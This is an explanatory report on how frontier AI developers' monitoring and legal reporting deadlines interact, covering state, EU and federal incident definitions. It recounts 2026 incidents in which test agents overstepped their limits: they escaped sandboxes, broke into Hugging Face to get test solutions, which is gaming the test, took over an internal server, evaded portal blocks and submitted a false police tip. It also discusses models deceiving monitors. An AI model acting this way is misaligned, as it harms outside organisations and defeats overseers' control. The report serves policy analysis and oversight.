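# Incident reporting by frontier AI developers: how internal monitoring meets legal deadlines

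## From a monitoring alert to a government notice

Incident reporting by frontier AI developers means that companies building the most capable AI models tell a government authority when a model has caused serious harm or escaped the limits its developer set. Several laws now require these reports within hours or days, usually counted from when the company learns of the incident. When it learns depends on its *monitoring*, the automated and human checking of what its models do in training, testing, internal use and public use. If a model misbehaves in May but the company doesn't learn of it until August, a report sent the next morning may still be on time.

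### Agents, and tests that reach real systems

The California and New York laws apply to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Computing used for later modifications of the model counts towards the total. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* finds the two definitions nearly identical, except that New York exempts academic research at universities and covers only models with some connection to the state. *Large frontier developers*, those whose annual revenue including affiliates exceeds $500 million, have extra duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

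Most of the incidents that worry regulators in 2026 involve *agents*. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), describes how agents are usually built. An agent has at least one generative model at its core, surrounded by "scaffolding", software that gives the model tools such as a command line or a web browser. A larger agent may contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them.

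A model can affect people outside the laboratory before it is released. To test whether an agent can repair software or operate a website, developers must have it try, and in training it attempts such tasks many times. Developers run these tasks in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment stocked with practice copies of real things. But some sandboxes need a connection to the outside, for instance to download code, and a mistake in the settings can open another. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to design their security on the expectation that agents will "frequently" find and exploit such gaps.

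An incident can happen without malice, while a model is carrying out its assigned task. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted that.

Versions under test can also be riskier than the ones eventually released to the public. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased agents that run with reduced safeguards. Such agents often work on long tasks with little human supervision. No customer or independent researcher is watching them either, so the developer's own monitoring is the main chance of catching a mistake.

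### Five points in time

An invented example helps to separate the stages. A frontier developer called Arden is testing an unreleased agent by having it fix bugs in a copy of a freight company's booking software. The agent discovers that the server it downloads code from also passes traffic to the open internet. It finds a password in the copied files that still works, and uses it to log in to the company's real booking system and read customer records.

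| Point | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent logs in to the real booking system | Monday, 14:00 |
| Alert | A monitor flags a connection from the sandbox to an unknown address | Monday, 14:20 |
| Recognition | An engineer reads the logs and realises that the system was real and the agent had no permission to enter it | Thursday, 15:00 |
| Notice | Arden sends a report to the state authority | Friday, 17:00 |
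| Public statement | Arden publishes an account on its website | Three weeks later |

An *alert* is a monitor's signal that some activity needs review. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. An agent triggered Monday afternoon's alert by trying to reach an address that was not on the permitted list, and the alert looked like hundreds of others. It waited in a queue for *triage*, the first review, which sorts alerts by urgency and discards the false ones. Arden's computers held all the evidence on Monday, but nobody at Arden knew that anything had happened.

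*Detection delay* is the time from the event to the moment someone at the developer recognises it, here 73 hours. *Notification delay* is the time from that recognition to the notice, here 26 hours. The monitor raised an alert 20 minutes after the event, but the alert then sat in a queue for 72 hours and 40 minutes. Having someone read the alerts each evening would save Arden almost three days, whereas a faster monitor would save only minutes.

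The distinction matters because it affects when the legal deadline starts to run. If it runs from discovery, and discovery means Thursday at 15:00, Arden reported in 26 hours and looks prompt, even though 99 hours had passed since the login. A regulator might argue that Arden already had the facts on Monday at 14:20. Who is right depends on what state of knowledge starts the deadline under each law.

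Real cases do not always follow the order in the table. A developer may get no alert and first learn of an incident from a stranger's email. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies' announcements, the companies that the agents had breached and government evaluators. For this reason, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to give affected outsiders a way to contact them.

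However, outsiders can't be relied on to notice an incident. Some of the organisations whose systems OpenAI and Anthropic models entered during tests never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. If the freight company had also missed the login and Arden's engineer had dismissed the alert, the incident would have gone undetected, and a deadline that runs from actual discovery would never have started.

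### Why governments ask for reports

Arden's logs, sandbox and unreleased agent are all on Arden's own machines, so a regulator would have to know there was something to look for before checking them. The main argument for compulsory reports starts from this imbalance. Its best-known version is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested in September 2024. California's law, SB 53, follows the approach the report called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state trusts the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check the companies' claims.

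Bommasani and colleagues cite the oil industry as a warning. From the 1960s to the 1980s, energy companies studied the climate in-house. ExxonMobil's researchers made global warming projections that were 63 to 83 per cent accurate, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues point to the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 large developers on how much they disclose. The developers averaged 47 per cent on risks, 31 per cent on measures against those risks and 15 per cent on the effects of models once in use.

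Compulsory reports would narrow the gap. A regulator who collects reports of actual harm can learn of dangers that nobody had thought to list in advance. Comparing reports from different companies may reveal a weakness that their systems share, so that other developers can fix it before it causes trouble. Bommasani and colleagues also expected the burden to be modest, since a company has to file only when something has gone wrong. They could draw on existing schemes in aviation, vaccination and cybersecurity.

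They also listed difficulties. Government staff have to read the reports, and administering compulsory cyber-incident reports in the United States is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. Compliance can be poor even where the law requires reporting, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They added, in a single sentence, that for reports to be accurate, those who file them "must be equipped to monitor for the reportable event".

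That condition is where the comparison with oil breaks down. ExxonMobil had finished studies and contradicted them in public, whereas Arden, between Monday and Thursday, had nothing to conceal except an alert that nobody had read. A duty to report discourages concealment but does much less about ignorance, unless some other duty or incentive makes the company look for incidents.

The argument comes from a chapter on reporting harm after a model's release, though the people who made it argued elsewhere that oversight should extend to internal testing. It now also applies to testing, where many of the incidents of 2026 arose. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty under US law to disclose it publicly, unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors,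 harm to consumers or an industry-specific rule. GovAI wants legislators to extend compulsory reporting explicitly to training, evaluation and internal use.

### The authority, the affected party and the public

Arden's notice on Friday afternoon went to a government office. It did not help the freight company, whose password still worked and was known to a stranger. If Arden had also telephoned the freight company at 09:00 on Friday, the notification delay would have been 18 hours for the affected party and 26 for the authority. The freight company needs to know which account the agent used and which records it read, so that it can change the password and look for damage. The authority needs enough information to judge how serious the event was and whether other organisations are in danger.

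The freight company has had an ordinary cybersecurity break-in, but for Arden this is a newer kind of incident because the AI system is the source of the trouble rather than the target. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* draws this distinction from the federal guidance. The two kinds of incident bring separate duties. Merken and Scarcella note that all 50 US states require companies to tell individuals about breaches that expose certain kinds of personal information. The freight company may therefore have to notify its own customers, but if it never saw the login, it can't do so until Arden tells it about the incident.

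Slides from a federal workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. They distinguish it from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A blog post about an incident is not a report in the legal sense. A report to an authority does not necessarily reach the public. In California, the receiving office compiles an anonymised annual report for the legislature and the governor.

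It also makes sense to tell the public last, because Arden's full account would describe a hole in its sandbox and a password that worked. Bommasani and colleagues advise giving the details of a vulnerability first to those who can repair it. But waiting for repairs could delay the public account indefinitely.

Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA sets out separate practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. According to The Vanguard USA, it advises sharing details publicly as early as feasible, where appropriate. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, says the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

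### The rules as of December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, under which annual independent audits begin in 2028. Tam gives these dates in *United States* and adds that the federal bills on the subject are not yet law. The main US federal text is the key practices of October 2026, which are voluntary. The EU AI Act's reporting regime is already in operation, and OpenAI has notified EU authorities of one incident.

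Federal incident reporting may not stay voluntary for long. President Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, and within days it called incident reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no penalty or means of checking compliance. The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that it is considering compulsory reporting. California may tighten its rules too. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that an expert panel convened by Newsom proposed changes including wider reporting and a shorter deadline, though the legislature has not yet acted on them.

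US federal documents now use the term "super intelligence", or SI, where others say AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed the government to make the substitution where legally possible and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports. The standards institute, NIST, invited people to a workshop in May on "AI incident management", and its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), uses the new term for the same event. Philosophers and AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The federal term does not imply such capability, so an "SI agent" in the October guidance is an AI agent of the kind Arden was testing.

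## How long the 2026 incidents went undetected and unreported

Three of the main incidents of 2026 have dates for both the developer's discovery and its notice to the victim. In all three, the developer took longer to discover the incident than to notify the victim afterward. The difference was largest in Philadelphia, where Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent the police a false tip, and nine more to tell them.

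Parnes, an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions in training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. He thinks the true number is probably over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. Most of the dates come from the developers because they hold the logs, though victims and governments have confirmed some.

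### Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks got out of their sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents had inferred that the solutions to their test might be stored there. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cites Hugging Face's own dates, according to which the agents entered on 11 July and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

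Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose models were behind it. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement. It did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

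OpenAI's August technical report gives the rest of the sequence. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the evaluation. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with a break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this reply is how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection that day and the public on 21 July.

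The detection delay was therefore nine days and the notification delay less than one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* is about right on the length but suggests that OpenAI withheld the news, when by OpenAI's dates it was unaware of the incident for nearly all of that time.

Nine days is also the most favourable count, because OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble well before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team observed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. A second alert, on 5 July, led responders to an internal server that agents had taken over. They took it offline the same day, and on 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw in the server's software to its maker, JFrog. Cyber evaluations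 resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were on the public internet again, three days before they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI took nine days to understand what its agents were doing if the count starts at the break-in, or 55 days if it starts at their earlier escape from the sandbox on 26 May. OpenAI's staff read the alerts and acted on them, unlike the staff of the invented developer Arden, who left an alert unread in a queue. But they handled each alert as a contained technical problem. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the messages the agents were leaving for one another, and that some early signals could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out, agents were still extending their access inside OpenAI's own systems.

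Outside scrutiny of this timeline is limited. At OpenAI's request, two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the incident and published 91 pages on the same day as OpenAI's own report. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That window leaves out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and the two days in which OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI's own account is the main evidence of what its staff saw and when.

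### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around the blocks on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that it had reached any individual's Medicare details, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the model reached four Australian government systems in all.

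OpenAI found the breach itself, about eight weeks after it happened. It says it found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs because of Hugging Face. According to emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the company had recorded the breach by 12 August. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

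OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 54 days, then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling anyone in the Australian government. The full interval was 83 days, because it was already 19 June in eastern Australia when the breach happened. Bot Mutiny and Parnes both use 84 days, the difference between Albanese's dates of 18 June and 10 September, but those dates are from different time zones.

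Albanese said he had told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company took "way too long" to give notice, and he called the way it did so "unacceptable". The notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Someone read it on 11 September. Services Australia passed it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity and intelligence agency, on 15 September, and Albanese's office heard about it the following weekend. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email arrived. The government caused some of the delay, but a call from OpenAI to the right office would probably have prevented most of it. Richard Marles, the deputy leader, had met Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach.

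OpenAI says it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting can prevent mistakes, since a first account is often wrong, but OpenAI had not waited in a case only weeks earlier. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, a day after making the connection, when its review had barely begun, and promised a technical report later. It could likewise have sent Services Australia a short warning in August and explained the details afterwards.

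### What Anthropic found in its old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 *transcripts* (stored logs of what a model wrote and did during a test), all from cybersecurity evaluations, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

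In each incident, a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, gained access to a real organisation's systems during an exercise that was supposed to involve only fictional targets. One version, Opus 4.7, attacked a company's website in four runs. Another, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes. One of those systems belonged to a security company. The last, an internal research model, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and got into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the system was not part of the exercise. That conclusion was in Anthropic's logs, but nobody at Anthropic acted on it until the July search.

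Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations had noticed anything before Anthropic told them. Anthropic was still trying to reach one of them at the time of publication, so the public heard about that break-in before the victim did. If the search began after 21 July, Anthropic had known for nine days at most, so its delay in notifying the organisations it had reached by then was short.

The search had also missed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek dates the break-in to January 2026, so it had gone undetected for at least six months when Anthropic discovered it in August. Anthropic found it in a separate batch of transcripts, which the scan had not covered, while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, and might not have found it otherwise. Anthropic later extended the search to 481 million transcripts and said that it had notified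 all the affected parties, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Anthropic's explanation changed over the same weeks. It first said that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a mistake in the settings had connected them. In September it added that the models had also tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. The July post was therefore incomplete on both the number of incidents and their causes, though Anthropic had warned in it that its understanding might change. The organisations Anthropic had reached were still better off for hearing in July.

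Anthropic then turned to less serious cases, including tests in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. Contact with real systems was normal in these tests, whereas any such contact in the earlier break-ins was a sign of a problem, so Anthropic had to look at what the model did on each website. It published the results on 9 October. Portfolio's *Vízumokat igényelt és gyilkossági ügyet kreált az AI, azonnal közbelép a Trump-adminisztráció* (2026) reports that the cases included running commands on outside servers and obtaining data that normally requires payment.

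#### The visa forms

A Claude model filled in a live State Department visa form when the practice copy failed to load. The form was one of 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed. The department said that nobody had hacked its systems. Anthropic told officials on 8 October, a day before it told the public.

Accounts disagree about whether 19 of the 20 visa forms date from 2025 or 2026. A State Department official dated them to August 2025 and the other form to May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). The Greek edition of HuffPost, citing foreign press reports in *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, also puts the single form in May 2026 but puts the other 19 in August 2026. The official is the more direct source. If the official is right, the government waited more than 13 months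 to hear about the 19 forms, the longest wait in any of these cases. If HuffPost is right, it waited between 38 and 68 days. Anthropic says it found most of the October cases in the review it began in July, but there is no date for the discovery of the forms.

#### The false tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone matching a description near the scene. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions forbade the model to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms. Anthropic believes the model was producing sample text and not trying to mislead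 anyone.

A spam filter caught the tip, so no investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the department on 7 October and met police officials the next day. It also stopped the test that produced the tip and added a check for future ones. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

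The police were generous about the length. The Philadelphia incident was discovered on 28 September, 72 days after it happened on 18 July, and the notice came on day 81. Parnes compares the 72 days with 84 for the Australian case, but the first figure ends at discovery and the second at notice. Measured from event to notice, the Philadelphia case took 81 days and the Australian case 83. The totals are similar, but OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify Australia after it knew, while Anthropic took nine to notify Philadelphia.

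### Google's test in May

Much less is known about Google. In May 2026 its Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report. Parnes says that Google took roughly four months to confirm it. That interval runs from the event to a public statement, so it doesn't show when Google learned of the break-in or when it told the companies. Google may have learned of it within hours and told the three companies the same week, or it may have found out in September. The break-in that Anthropic found in August happened in January, four months before Gemini's, although the Ukrainian report describes Gemini's as the first known case of its kind.

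### The two delays side by side

In the table, the notification delay ends with the first notice to the affected party. For Hugging Face, the discovery date is 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| Incident | Event | Who noticed first | Detection delay | Notification delay | Longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July 2026 | The victim | 9 days | Less than 1 day | Detection |
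| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI, in a later search of logs | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | Detection |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, in a later search of logs | 72 days | 9 days | Detection |
| 19 visa forms (Anthropic) | August 2025 or August 2026 | Anthropic, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| One visa form (Anthropic) | May 2026 | Anthropic, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown (130 to 160 days in total) | Unknown |
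| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Unknown | Anthropic, in a later search of logs | Unknown | About 9 days at most for those reached by 30 July | Unknown |
| Fourth organisation (Anthropic) | January 2026 | Anthropic, in a later search of logs | At least 6 months | Unknown, probably under 2 months | Detection |
| Three companies (Google) | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (about 4 months to public confirmation) | Unknown |

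If a law had required every developer to notify the victim within one day of discovery, and every developer had obeyed, Hugging Face would have heard no sooner. The Philadelphia police would have heard on 29 September, after 73 days instead of 81, and Services Australia by 13 August, after 55 days instead of 83. Australia's improvement is substantial, about as much as OpenAI would have achieved by finding the breach in half the time. But the law would not have shortened the 72 days before discovery in Philadelphia or the 54 in Australia, because the deadline would have started only at discovery.

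The same limit applies to the White House's demand, made on the day Anthropic published its October findings, that companies disclose incidents immediately. Anthropic could have complied fully and still told Philadelphia ten weeks after the event. The company's own remedy addresses detection. HuffPost reports that it has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. This implies that they did not reliably catch it before.

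Some of the long detection delays reflect when the companies started looking. OpenAI and Anthropic began their searches after the Hugging Face disclosure in July, so any incident from January or May was already months old when they found it. This explains less of the delay for the Philadelphia tip, which the model sent in the same month that Anthropic's review began. However, Anthropic searched for the most serious cases first, and it was late to reach a false tip sent during a test that permitted web access.

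More worryingly, most of the cases in the table might still be unknown if Hugging Face had missed its intruder, as the organisations that Anthropic's models entered missed theirs. Hugging Face's discovery led OpenAI to its own agents and then to the Medicare breach. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its transcripts, where it found four break-ins and then most of the cases it published in October. The table can include only incidents that somebody eventually found, so it is weak evidence of how long a typical incident goes unnoticed.

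Victims also lose evidence during long delays. Parnes notes that organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. An organisation with that policy would have been nine days from deleting the relevant logs when Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip, and seven days from deleting them when OpenAI's email reached Services Australia. It would already have deleted its logs of the January break-in and the May visa form, leaving the developer's transcripts as the main record of what the model did.

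## Which events must be reported

US state laws mostly require a report only when someone has died or been injured, and as far as outsiders know, the incidents of 2026 injured nobody. A developer can discover that its agent broke into another company's systems and have no clear duty to tell California. EU law covers more events. The US federal definitions cover even more, but they come from voluntary guidance.

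The term for a reportable event varies by regime. California, New York and Illinois require reports of *critical safety incidents*, and the EU AI Act requires reports of *serious incidents*. The federal guidance of October 2026 defines *control incidents* and *near misses*. An event can meet one of these definitions without meeting any of the others.

### Critical safety incidents in three states

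The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four categories of critical safety incident. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define the same four in almost identical wording.

| Category | What has to happen | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
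| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialises | The resulting harm |
| Loss of control | A frontier model escapes control | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

A model's *weights* are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy can run the model. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of Arden's best model, Arden would not have to report the theft under the weights category until it led to at least one injury, of any severity. The same injury threshold applies to loss of control, a term that none of the three laws defines.

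*Catastrophic risk* does have a definition, and the bar is very high. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
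- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Property can be intangible, so stolen data could count towards the billion dollars, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not. The laws also exclude risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A July 2025 draft of the California bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to the California State Assembly. Halving it made no difference to the 2026 cases, because none came close to either figure.

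Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Developers test whether their models will lie to them, and without this exception a test that elicited deception might itself be a reportable incident.

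On these definitions, the report that Arden sent to the state authority on Friday was probably voluntary, because nobody was hurt when Arden's agent read the freight company's records and the agent did not try to mislead Arden. If the agent had disguised its login as a routine code download so that the monitor would ignore it, it would have used deception against monitoring during a test of bug fixing. Arden would still have had to decide whether the theft of some freight records showed a materially greater risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

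The laws apply to incidents inside a company as well as outside it, so it makes no difference that Arden's agent was unreleased. All three require the official reporting form to include whether an incident was associated with internal use of a model. Most test incidents are still excluded because a reportable incident must involve an injury.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly broader definition. Their weights category includes property damage, and all four categories cover any foundation model, whether or not it exceeds the computing threshold. This definition only helps determine which employees the law protects and does not widen the developer's own duty to report.

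### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
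- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death meets the definition, and property damage doesn't have to reach a billion dollars. The definition also covers harm that a model causes "indirectly", so if a model gives a hospital the wrong dose and a doctor relies on it, the model may still count as a cause of the patient's injury.

For the companies in this report, the duty to report comes from Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold. A recital to the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes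 the duty as covering serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". That wording is a good reason to think testing is included, though a recital explains a law and does not impose a duty.

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for leaving the threshold for a "serious" incident vague. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) also found the definition abstract, and credited the Commission's draft guidance with making it more concrete. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that this guidance is for providers of high-risk systems, who report to national authorities under a different article. It is useful here mainly because it shows how the Commission reads the shared definition. The Commission's reading is narrow on fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission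 publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* reports that only significant, large-scale interference with these rights counts, for example by a recruitment system that discriminates.

Developers of general-purpose models have a more specific text, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its ninth commitment covers serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must watch outside sources such as media reports and incident databases, give users and third parties a way to report, and notify the authorities on a timetable that depends on severity.

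The Code sets a separate reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not list. These include cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights to an outside system. A developer that follows the Code would therefore report a stolen model even if no one had been injured. A company that relied on the Act alone would have to classify the theft as one of the four results above, most plausibly serious harm to property.

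### Control incidents and near misses in the federal guidance

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies' examples go well beyond hacking and include an agent moving physical machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders, making unauthorised payments or exploiting a setting that a person got wrong.

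Arden's agent easily fits this description because its task was confined to a copy of the booking software. The task implicitly ruled out using the freight company's password, even if Arden never wrote that down.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent obeys them. It also excludes actions caused by a backdoor, a hidden weakness that someone deliberately put in the model so they could control it later. The agencies classify these actions as instructed, even though the instruction came from the wrong person, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. According to National Law Review, the distinction is meant to isolate cases in which the agent itself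 departed from its mandate. Hijacking an agent is a more familiar security problem, and the usual cybersecurity definitions still apply to it.

That is sensible if the aim is to learn how agents behave when nobody is attacking them, but it makes classification harder. Suppose a thief had hidden a line in the booking software's documentation telling any AI agent to log in to the real system. The freight company would have suffered the same intrusion, and Arden's network logs might have looked the same too. Arden would have to read what the agent had read, and perhaps its reasoning, to tell whether this was a control incident.

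A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If Arden's agent had found the password and tried to use it, but a filter had blocked the attempt, that would be a near miss. Arden would learn that the filter worked and that the next agent might try the same thing. The boundary between a near miss and a control incident is not always clear. An agent that reaches the open internet but does nothing there may already have compromised a limit on its task. If so, the event is a control incident, as well as a near miss for a more serious one.

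The older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers near misses, since it includes events that "imminently" jeopardise information or a computer system. The state AI laws have no equivalent, except perhaps in the deception category.

### The Hugging Face break-in

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied the state definition to the Hugging Face break-in within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July. It concluded that state law "arguably" did not require a report. Nobody had been injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could still apply.

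The definition requires that the agents both deceived OpenAI and subverted its controls. They got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen solutions, which looks like cheating. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may have been using every available means to solve the task, and that the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they did. OpenAI's later technical report described agents that took over an internal server and left messages for one another. This is strong evidence that they subverted controls but weaker evidence of deception, since an agent can bypass a control without misleading anyone about it.

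The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. The company was trying to get the model to hack, but not to deceive OpenAI, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that the test's designers had considered an attack on a real company.

They think catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential damage somewhat, and one break-in with limited losses falls far short of mass injury. However, the definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. A regulator could reasonably argue that only the scale was missing, and that the deception category is meant to catch a model before it can cause harm on that scale. But the law requires a *material* increase in risk, and nobody has established what counts as material.

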